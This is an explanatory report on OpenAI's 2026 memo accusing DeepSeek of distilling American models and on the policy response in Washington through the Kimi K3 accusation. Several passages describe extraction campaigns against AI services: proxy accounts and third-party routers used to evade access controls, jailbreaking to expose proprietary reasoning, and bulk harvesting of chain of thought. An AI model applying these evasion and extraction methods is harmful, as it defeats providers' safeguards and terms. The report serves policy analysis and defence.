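# How Washington Responded to OpenAI's Warning About DeepSeek and Distillation

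## OpenAI's memo and the practice it describes

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The memo accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer in Hangzhou, of training its models on the outputs of American ones. This technique, called distillation, trains one AI model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers everywhere use it, often on their own models. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek was using it on models whose terms of service forbid customers to build competitors from their answers, and that people at DeepSeek had disguised where their requests came from to do so.

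Washington cared about distillation largely because of chips. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, expecting a shortage of computing power to hold Chinese developers back. Distillation partly gets around that shortage because the answers come from a model that someone else has paid to train and run. In the months after the memo, Congress and the executive branch considered responses ranging from sharing warnings between companies to imposing financial sanctions on Chinese firms.

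### What OpenAI told the committee

OpenAI sent the memo, titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", to the House Select Committee on China, which examines American rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In an April 2025 report, the committee had already judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1, the model that made the company's name. On the day OpenAI sent the memo, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called the practice "part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill", according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

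Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (2026) quotes the two sentences in which OpenAI accuses DeepSeek. OpenAI wrote that it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including using third-party routers (services that pass a customer's requests on to a model) to hide their source. It also wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed code to draw outputs from American models automatically, for distillation. OpenAI also pointed to networks of unauthorized resellers. It tied most of the activity on its platform to China and some to Russia, and conceded that the activity had grown more sophisticated despite its efforts to remove the users responsible.

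DeepSeek was not the only suspect. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony that the America First Policy Institute's director of AI policy gave to the same committee in April, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had seen suspicious behaviour from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.)

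A provider can learn this kind of information from its own records. OpenAI described its detection methods in the memo. According to Semafor's summary, software and human reviewers look for users who have the model score other answers, try to extract its reasoning, or generate synthetic data in bulk. The passages that Reuters, Bloomberg and Mahmood quote are far less detailed. They include no number of accounts or requests, no dates, and no explanation of how OpenAI connected an account with a DeepSeek employee. They also don't name a DeepSeek model trained on the harvested answers. OpenAI would find it hard to identify one, because a provider can see requests and answers, but only the customer knows what went into the training set. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

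OpenAI was also complaining about a competitor. DeepSeek charges no monthly subscription, and the Taipei Times notes that cheap imitation could threaten American companies that have put billions of dollars into infrastructure and charge for premium services. OpenAI also raised safety and national security concerns. It argued that safeguards are often lost when a developer copies capabilities through distillation, which could make misuse in biology or chemistry easier, and it noted that DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make its allegation false, but it does give the company a reason to state the allegation as strongly as it can.

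In the passage Mahmood quotes, OpenAI makes a mild request of government, asking it to work "with industry to establish norms and best practices on distillation defenses". Reuters, Bloomberg and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that summarized the memo in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), report no request for export controls on model outputs. Nor do they report a request for know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would legally require AI companies to verify who their customers are. All three summaries could have left such requests out, but the lack of any mention is a reason not to assume that the memo contained every later proposal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told reporters that distillation was "ultimately" a technical question, according to Semafor.

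### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights) until those probabilities fit the training text. In pre-training, that text is a large share of the public internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model with a much smaller set of better material, such as worked solutions to hard problems. Good post-training material is scarce and expensive, but a stronger model can produce it on demand.

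The student's developer first chooses prompts, which largely determine what the student will learn. Thousands of programming tasks will improve its coding far more than thousands of geometry problems. The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software communicate with a model, and stores the replies. The most useful replies contain the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer, because a student can learn a method from it as well as a result. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning for this reason, though imperfectly, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

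Next comes filtering. The developer throws out duplicates, wrong answers and reasoning that reaches the right answer by a faulty step. What remains is a set of pairs, each with a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. In the last step, supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the student's parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible over all the pairs:

−Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

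Training teaches the student to give a high probability to each token in the teacher's answer. The loss is large where the student gives the teacher's token a low probability and close to zero where it gives that token a probability near one. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new, similar prompts the way the teacher would.

This differs from the procedure that gave distillation its name, which Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces to Google researchers working on image and speech recognition in 2015. (Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.) In the older method, the student model learns to match the probabilities the teacher model assigns to all the possible answers. A teacher that gives a photograph 90 per cent for "husky" and 9 per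 cent for "wolf" provides more information than the label "husky" alone. An outsider who buys answers from a closed model, one available only through its owner's service, generally gets text without these probabilities, so distilling a closed model is mostly a way of producing training data.

Besides giving the student answers to copy, the stronger model can clean training data from another source or grade the student in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts problems and receives a reward for solving them. CNAS points out that almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a program still works in every respect after being translated into another language. OpenAI reported both uses in its memo, and Mahmood takes them as a sign that the practice had evolved since R1. Reuters explained distillation as grading alone.

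The student's developer does not obtain the teacher's weights in any of these cases. Unlike someone who steals the weights, a developer who distils a model gets only its answers and must still supply a base model, computing power and a training process. Toner therefore describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip certain phases of development, not a way to steal a model wholesale, and doubts that it is the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely behind American ones. Distillation is also hard to stop because it uses the answers a company sells to its customers, so securing the weights does not prevent it.

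### Permission makes the difference

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The German company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and released them as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In both cases, the same company owns the original and distilled models, so consent isn't an issue.

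Distilling somebody else's model can be legitimate too. CNAS notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Academics distil commercial models for research, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this so long as they are not building a commercial rival. The issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also sets apart the cases that developers authorize, such as adapting a model to the life sciences. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded.

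Distilling a company's model is unauthorized when it breaches the company's terms of use. It can be technically identical to permitted distillation. A university group and a rival company might send the same ten thousand prompts and receive the same answers, differing only in who they are and what they intend to build. A company that looks only at the prompts will therefore either miss rivals or block honest customers. Toner warns of the second error, and according to Mahmood, OpenAI acknowledged in its memo that wanting to allow permitted uses makes enforcement harder.

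Washington's language about distillation is often stronger than the law clearly supports. Moolenaar said "steal", FDD wrote of stolen intellectual property, and Mahmood refers at one point to "illegal distillation". According to Toner, the American companies determined that their terms of service had been breached, "i.e. a contractual violation". She adds that recreating a competitor's training data might also count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Fraudulent accounts may raise separate legal questions. Still, a breach of contract is ordinarily a matter for the company whose contract was broken, and much of the policy argument is about whether government should treat this one as more serious.

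### The claims of 2025

OpenAI had been making the accusation for a year. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the model's quality and reported low training cost startled American investors and officials. Within days, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorization. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" leading American models. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

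Later accounts state the allegation more firmly than the reports of the time did. FDD writes that OpenAI and Microsoft both "claimed" R1 had trained partly on ChatGPT, but those reports describe an investigation into whether DeepSeek had taken data improperly. The public evidence was also weaker than Sacks's phrase suggests. Mahmood points out that V3, the base model for R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. This could mean that DeepSeek had queried OpenAI's service, but a model can also pick up the habit from ordinary web pages, which by early 2025 included a lot of text written by ChatGPT. Citing DeepSeek's paper on R1, Mahmood also says the company's early effort involved a few accounts and a few thousand samples. If those numbers are right, the effort was small compared with what American companies would describe in 2026.

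In March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. The company described a contest between "American-led AI built on democratic principles" and authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. It said R1 showed how close the competition had become, and it compared the risks of relying on DeepSeek with those of relying on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that Washington had spent years pushing out of Western networks. OpenAI's February 2026 memo returned to this theme and added new allegations about conduct on the company's platform.

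### What Google and Anthropic disclosed

Two other American developers published their own findings that month. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and other misuse of the company's products, published a report on the same day as OpenAI's memo. It described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to extract a model's chain of thought. Google did not identify who was behind it, as CNAS observes. Toner and Mahmood nevertheless count Google among the companies that have accused Chinese firms, and CNAS, later in the same paper, lists Google's report among those that name particular Chinese entities "with high confidence". Google's report is good evidence that large-scale extraction happens, but much weaker evidence against China than these accounts imply.

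Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the fullest disclosure on 23 February. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and said the developers had used commercial proxy services that resell access.

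Anthropic also explained that it linked one campaign to MiniMax through request metadata and signs in the technical infrastructure behind the requests, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. It caught the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model in question. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. That shift is more persuasive evidence than anything in the quoted parts of OpenAI's memo, because an ordinary customer with a product to run has little reason to switch so abruptly, but this is Anthropic's own interpretation of records that outsiders cannot inspect.

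According to Mahmood, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, which leaves around three million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. By Anthropic's figures, then, DeepSeek, the focus of OpenAI's memo, accounted for at most a fifth of the activity.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges in Anthropic's total amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, and concludes that even a third of Anthropic's total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". By these estimates, a third would be about eight to twenty-one times as large. That is still a lot of data, if the estimate of tokens per exchange holds and the recipients kept most of what they collected.

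Anthropic argued in its disclosure that no company could solve the problem alone and called for a joint response from AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. A few months later, in a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare describes, it accused operators "affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen", the Chinese technology group and its AI laboratory, of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is nearly twice the February total, and almost all of it came after the White House promised to act against such campaigns in a memorandum of 23 April.

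By then the discussion in Washington had moved well beyond norms and best practices. Just Security, a law and policy journal, wrote that it was "now clear" that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Officials who agreed had some strong policy tools available.

### Export controls and sanctions in brief

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It decides on licence applications, usually in consultation with other departments, and investigates violations.

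It enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items in the United States, American-origin items anywhere, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. Most ordinary goods don't need one.

The Entity List, which is part of those regulations, covers foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government believes act, or may act, against American national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed party the items specified in its entry, often everything the EAR covers, must first get a licence, and BIS often starts from a presumption of refusal. Listing does not freeze a company's assets or, by itself, stop Americans from buying from it.

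The 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American financial sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the act allows the government to block foreign parties' property and forbid dealings with them. The Treasury Department administers most of these sanctions. They can cut a company off from American banks and customers, and in practice from many foreign banks too, because few of those banks will risk losing access to the dollar.

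## How Congress and the White House took up the charge, February to April 2026

The House Select Committee on China, which received OpenAI's memo, had reached its conclusions about DeepSeek ten months earlier, based partly on what OpenAI told it. During that first investigation, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and that R1 reasoned and phrased things much as those models did. Moolenaar's "steal, copy, and kill" remark on 12 February was consistent with the committee's earlier view. The larger change came over the next ten weeks, when the White House adopted the accusation and the State Department told American diplomats to spread it abroad.

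### The hearing of 16 April

On 16 April, the committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", which covered chips as well as distillation. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) began with chip smuggling and a $2.5 billion case that the Justice Department had announced the month before.

He connected the two subjects by arguing that Chinese laboratories preferred to steal finished models because they were short of chips. "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google have all verified that this is happening," he said, according to Asia Times. "Verified" is too strong a word for accusations by the alleged victims, and Google had not attributed the campaign it reported to China.

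Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, also pressed the witnesses on distillation, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. The witnesses seem to have been less interested. The Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for American manufacturing, reports in *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* that they turned to "more obvious problems". One witness compared selling China cutting-edge AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race.

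OpenAI's memo entered the record through Mahmood's written testimony, which cited it in five footnotes. He proposed an anti-distillation task force to circulate best practices and share intelligence about attacks. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center would work on it with industry, other intelligence offices, the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The proposal was close to what OpenAI had asked for, but it added the intelligence agencies.

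Mahmood doubted that the government had the staff for this kind of work. CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees and had received $30 million since 2023, yet two official documents alone had given it at least 21 tasks. He also conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

### The Select Committee's report

On the day of the hearing, the House Select Committee on China also released a report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). Seven of its eight findings concern chips, the machines that make them, cloud access to chips, and weak enforcement. The eighth covers distillation and quotes OpenAI's memo alongside the disclosures from Anthropic and Google.

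The newest part of that finding is about transfer stations, which are grey-market resellers that pass requests from users in barred regions to American models. The committee traced many of them to two free programs, One API and New API, whose code other developers had copied and modified about 11,000 times. One reseller, CloseAI, advertised "model distillation training", claimed Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as customers, and included a "ban cost" in its fees to cover the accounts it expected American companies to shut down. Another, Chatfire, supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and said it handled over $1 million of API usage a day.

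Most of this comes from the websites of the resellers, who have reason to exaggerate their business. The committee acknowledged in a note that it had not confirmed whether the American companies knew about each service or had linked it to abuse. Many of the customers may simply have wanted to use a good model.

The committee was less careful about the role of the Chinese state. It called the distillation campaigns "state-adjacent, and strategically directed", largely because the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with Chinese intelligence. But an operator can carry traffic without directing it, and many ordinary Chinese businesses depend on the same two networks. The finding shows how the state might get the data, but not that officials ordered anyone to collect it.

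The committee made eight recommendations:

1. Congress should pass the MATCH Act, under which the State and Commerce Departments would ask allies for matching controls on chipmaking equipment and then close any remaining gaps alone.
2. It should pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require licences to export advanced AI chips to countries of concern, and the SCALE Act, which would tie export limits to what China can make for itself.
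3. It should direct BIS to require a licence for cloud access to controlled chips, and pass the Remote Access Security Act to put the bureau's authority beyond doubt.
4. It should use the MATCH Act to keep the most important chipmaking tools out of the whole of China and to stop companies servicing those already in advanced Chinese plants.
5. It should have BIS end the exceptions that let Chinese designers order chips from foreign manufacturers by staying under a transistor limit.
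6. It should pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to carry safeguards against diversion, and the STOP Shells Act, which would extend export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.
7. It should treat adversarial distillation as industrial espionage and set penalties to match.
8. It should raise the penalties for export violations, give investigators more resources and make chief executives personally certify high-risk licence applications.

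The seventh would have the Bureau of Emerging Threats assess whether distillation by state-affiliated firms threatens national security, and refer cases to the Justice Department under the laws on economic espionage and computer fraud. BIS would consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List, with a presumption that BIS would refuse licences. The Department of Homeland Security would get money for a centre where AI companies could exchange security warnings. The administration had proposed that centre in July 2025, but in February 2026 a federal cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for it.

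Congress would also define adversarial distillation as a form of controlled technology transfer. The committee's proposed definition is broad and sets no minimum scale. Extraction would qualify if it circumvented access controls, relied on fraudulent credentials, or broke terms of service that forbid training a competitor. The committee said the Chinese laboratories "are not merely violating platform terms of service", but such a violation alone could meet its definition. Elsewhere in the report, it acknowledged that it was using "steal" in a broad "strategic sense" that included conduct existing law doesn't always reach.

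### NSTM-4

The White House made its own accusation a week later. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), signed a memorandum to the heads of executive departments and agencies. OSTP lists it as the fourth of its National Science and Technology Memoranda (NSTM-4).

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios wrote that the government had information indicating that foreign entities, principally in China, were engaged in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The Next Web quotes him as saying, more firmly, that the United States "has evidence" of such campaigns. Neither phrase makes clear whether the information came from intelligence agencies or from the companies. Defense One (2026) points out that he named no firm in the memorandum.

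He was more specific about methods, writing that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to escape detection and jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) to expose proprietary information. He acknowledged that the resulting models don't match the full performance of the originals, but objected that they appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that their developers can remove security protocols and whatever keeps a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". He described more modest damage than Moolenaar, in whose account Chinese laboratories take the models themselves.

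The memorandum's title calls the practice adversarial distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the term covers industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities that extract capabilities through coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking. Kratsios's definition is much narrower than the committee's, which would also cover a lone developer who broke OpenAI's terms under his own name. "Industrial-scale" has no numerical threshold, so an official would have little guidance in a borderline case.

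Kratsios defended distillation itself as a "vital part" of a competitive AI industry and objected only to efforts aimed at undermining American research and development, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. He also criticized Chinese open-weight models, writing that there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" that came from malicious exploitation.

The memorandum commits the government to four actions. It would share information with American AI companies about foreign campaigns, including the tactics and actors involved. It would help those companies coordinate with one another. It would work with them on best practices for detecting distillation, limiting it and repairing the damage. It would also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. As Just Security and Asia Times report them, the commitments have no deadline, budget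 or lead agency.

The memorandum also did not bind anyone outside the government. Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect on issuance, but it was only a statement of intent. OSTP, which advises the president and coordinates science policy, cannot blacklist a company, freeze its assets or prosecute its staff. The memorandum did not require American AI companies to report distillation attempts they detected. Any agency that wanted to punish distillation would have to use its existing powers or wait for Congress to act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a sanctions bill, H.R. 8283, the day before the memorandum was issued.

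An article in Just Security defends the vagueness about punishment. It argues that if officials want to change how Chinese laboratories behave, they gain leverage by keeping the option to withhold penalties, because they can offer restraint in return for an end to the campaigns. That works only if the laboratories believe the penalties might come. The article acknowledges that sceptics could point to a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft. The sceptics had the stronger case in April, because no Chinese laboratory had yet faced any consequences for distillation.

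Moolenaar immediately welcomed the memorandum. In a House Select Committee on China press release, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), he promised to keep working on legislation to restrict China's access to technology through distillation. He credited his committee's report and did not mention OpenAI.

### The cable and Beijing's reply

The State Department was more open about naming companies. On 24 April it sent a cable to diplomatic and consular posts around the world, telling diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models" with their foreign counterparts. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), which carries a Reuters story on the cable, reports that the department mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The department also sent a separate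 message to Beijing for American diplomats to raise with the Chinese government, and a request for a démarche, a formal diplomatic representation.

The department sent the cable to warn other countries about the risks of using models distilled from American ones, and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". The cable also had a commercial side, because Chinese open-weight models were popular abroad and a foreign ministry that took the warning seriously might steer its own agencies and companies towards American products. Much of the argument came from NSTM-4, including Kratsios's sentences about selected benchmarks and missing safeguards, which the department repeated almost word for word. The passages that Reuters quotes add no evidence against the three firms.

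DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on the same day. Its technical paper described training V4 with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and teacher models then correct them. Asia Times reports that DeepSeek used ten teachers. The paper's use of the word "distillation" is not an admission that DeepSeek copied American models, because the term does not identify whose models the teachers were. DeepSeek had earlier said that V3 learned from data gathered on the web and that the company had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, but that denial did not cover later models or other American companies.

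China rejected the accusations. GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, reports that the Chinese embassy, responding to the White House, called the allegations "baseless" and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". On Friday the embassy told Reuters they were "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said much the same and urged Washington to choose scientific exchange over containment. None of these replies addressed the proxy accounts.

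A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted NSTM-4 as a sign that future export controls and sanctions would target models and algorithms more directly. It described the cable as a way to pursue an American domestic agenda abroad.

All this happened three weeks before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, planned for 14 May in Beijing, and during a truce the two governments had reached in their technology dispute the previous October. O'Brien's Associated Press story, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, cites an analyst who thought Trump might not want to upset Xi before the visit. Such caution would explain why the White House accused nobody by name in public while the State Department named three firms in an unpublished document. This is an inference, though, and Kratsios may have had other reasons, such as protecting sources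 or lacking a case against a particular company that he was ready to defend.

### How much of this goes back to OpenAI's memo

The documents do not show that OpenAI's memo set all of this in motion, though the order of events suggests it. The table below grades the evidence for each connection to the memo. "Direct citation" means that someone names or quotes the memo. "Shared source" means that officials made claims that OpenAI had also made, but that they could have taken from elsewhere. "Mere sequence" means that only the dates suggest a connection.

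| Action | Visible connection to the memo | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283, introduced 15 April | Moolenaar, whose committee received the memo, was an original cosponsor, but did not mention it when he welcomed the bill's approval | Mere sequence |
| Mahmood's testimony, 16 April | Five footnotes | Direct citation |
| Select Committee report, 16 April | Quotations and a footnote, beside Anthropic's and Google's disclosures | Direct citation |
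| NSTM-4, 23 April | Similar terms and proposals; no company named | Shared source |
| State Department cable, 24 April | Language from NSTM-4; three Chinese firms named | Shared source |

The committee's report is the only official document that directly cites OpenAI's memo, but the committee had already formed its view in April 2025, before the memo. Anthropic's disclosure also influenced the recommendations more than the memo did. The committee wanted BIS to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for the Entity List, the same three firms Anthropic had accused on 23 February. The quoted parts of OpenAI's memo name only DeepSeek.

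The same three appear in the State Department's cable. NSTM-4 also resembles Anthropic's account more than OpenAI's. Both Anthropic and Kratsios wrote of "industrial-scale" campaigns, and the tens of thousands of proxy accounts he described are consistent with Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts. He could have taken his figure from American intelligence, but Anthropic had already published a similar one.

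Some evidence points towards OpenAI too. It used the term "adversarial distillation" in its memo eleven days before the Frontier Model Forum published its brief under that title and ten weeks before Kratsios adopted the term. NSTM-4's commitment to develop best practices with industry also closely matches OpenAI's request. But OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the forum, so the term may have been in shared use by then. Mahmood's institute had also recommended on 31 March that government and industry develop standards on distillation together, and Anthropic had called for the kind of coordination between companies that Kratsios promised to support.

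Much the same would probably have happened if OpenAI had never written to the committee. Anthropic would still have published its more detailed accusation eleven days later, and Congress was already working on Chinese access to American chips. Asia Times reported that criticism of distillation in Washington had cooled for almost a year before the new reports revived it. This suggests that the February disclosures together had an effect, but OpenAI's share of it is hard to isolate. Kratsios cited no company in NSTM-4, so OpenAI's absence from it proves little, and any private briefings OpenAI gave officials would not have been cited.

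The administration returned to the subject in June, when a presidential memorandum directed senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency, to work with companies on keeping advanced models from being stolen, copied or compromised. GovExec (2026) lists distillation among the memorandum's concerns, along with the physical security of data centres. The memorandum's only connection to OpenAI's memo is that it came later, but unlike NSTM-4, it came from the president and assigned work to named officials.

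## Government accusations against named Chinese firms, July to September 2026

In April, Kratsios accused foreign entities of distilling American models without naming any. In July he named Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that Anthropic had accused in February, after the company released a model that seemed close to the American frontier.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred it for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see) to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese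 company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that K3 still trailed both models in overall performance.

Fortune (2026) gives K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable. DeepSeek charged far less for V4, at $0.87. K3 still attracted customers, and within days Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because its servers were close to their limit.

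Rumours that K3 was a distilled copy spread quickly. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied them on the morning of 21 July, Beijing time, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) in China's National Business Daily. He attributed K3's gains to original work on its architecture and training. He said one technique got as much out of 20 trillion tokens of training data as Moonshot would otherwise get out of 40 trillion, and another kept training costs from growing faster than the length of the text the model could handle.

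Huang had some support from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball had attacked K3 because he thought open-weight models would reduce the commercial returns on frontier research, but he conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

Huang denied that K3 replicated an existing model. This could be true even if Moonshot had used Claude's answers in post-training, because a developer can invent a new architecture and still buy or take some of its training material. Moonshot had not disclosed K3's training data when it released the model.

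### Bessent's watermarks and Kratsios's charge

Later on 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models, according to Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) reports that he also told Fox Business the administration could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were stealing from American companies.

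"Watermark" can mean two things here. In the technical sense, it is a pattern that a developer deliberately hides in a model's answers, for instance by making the model slightly more likely to use certain words. Readers would not notice the pattern, but a statistical test can detect it across many answers, and another model trained on enough of those answers may reproduce it. Finding such a pattern in a Chinese model would be strong evidence of distillation, though it would not show who collected the answers or how.

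People also use "watermark" loosely to mean any telltale resemblance. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes referred to itself as Claude. Ordinary web text in its training data could explain this, as it could explain why DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT. In the remarks that Fedasiuk and Global Times report, Bessent did not identify a model or describe a test, so nobody outside the government could tell which kind of evidence he had.

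Kratsios was more specific the next day, writing on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to Reuters (2026). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, which let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. He also wrote that the company had trained its models on servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to the German broadcaster DW, he claimed that Moonshot had bought such servers and had probably used others in Thailand.

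CyberScoop points out that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that K3 had learned from Fable. He did not publish the number of requests or a sample of the traffic. His remark about chips concerns a separate possible offence, and it slightly weakens the case that distillation explains K3, because a company with access to some of the best AI servers has less need of someone else's model.

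Kratsios again defended distillation that developers use to make smaller, more efficient models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes a new position in which the administration backed open-weight models while accusing the maker of a prominent one of theft. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, used harsher language, calling Moonshot's alleged conduct "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

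### The fifteen-day defence

CyberScoop received no response from Moonshot before publishing its story on Kratsios's charge. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so "we trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports his post alongside posts by outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

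Xian left out part of the timeline. Fable 5 was first available to the public from 9 to 12 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Anthropic then withdrew it because the Commerce Department had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Moonshot could therefore have started collecting the model's answers more than a month before K3's release, with a gap of about two and a half weeks while the model was unavailable.

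His argument counts against the claim that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's answers, because pre-training a model of that size takes far longer than two weeks. But Kratsios had said only that Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, and a developer can add distilled material near the end, when it fine-tunes a pre-trained model.

A rough calculation suggests Moonshot had time to collect enough data. Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges in about 45 days, or about 640,000 a day. At that rate, ten days would yield 6.4 million exchanges. At 9,000 tokens per exchange, the lower of Lambert's estimates, that would be about 58 billion tokens, nine times what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot would still have had to filter the data and train on it within days. The schedule was tight but possible, though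 that is far from proof that Moonshot did this.

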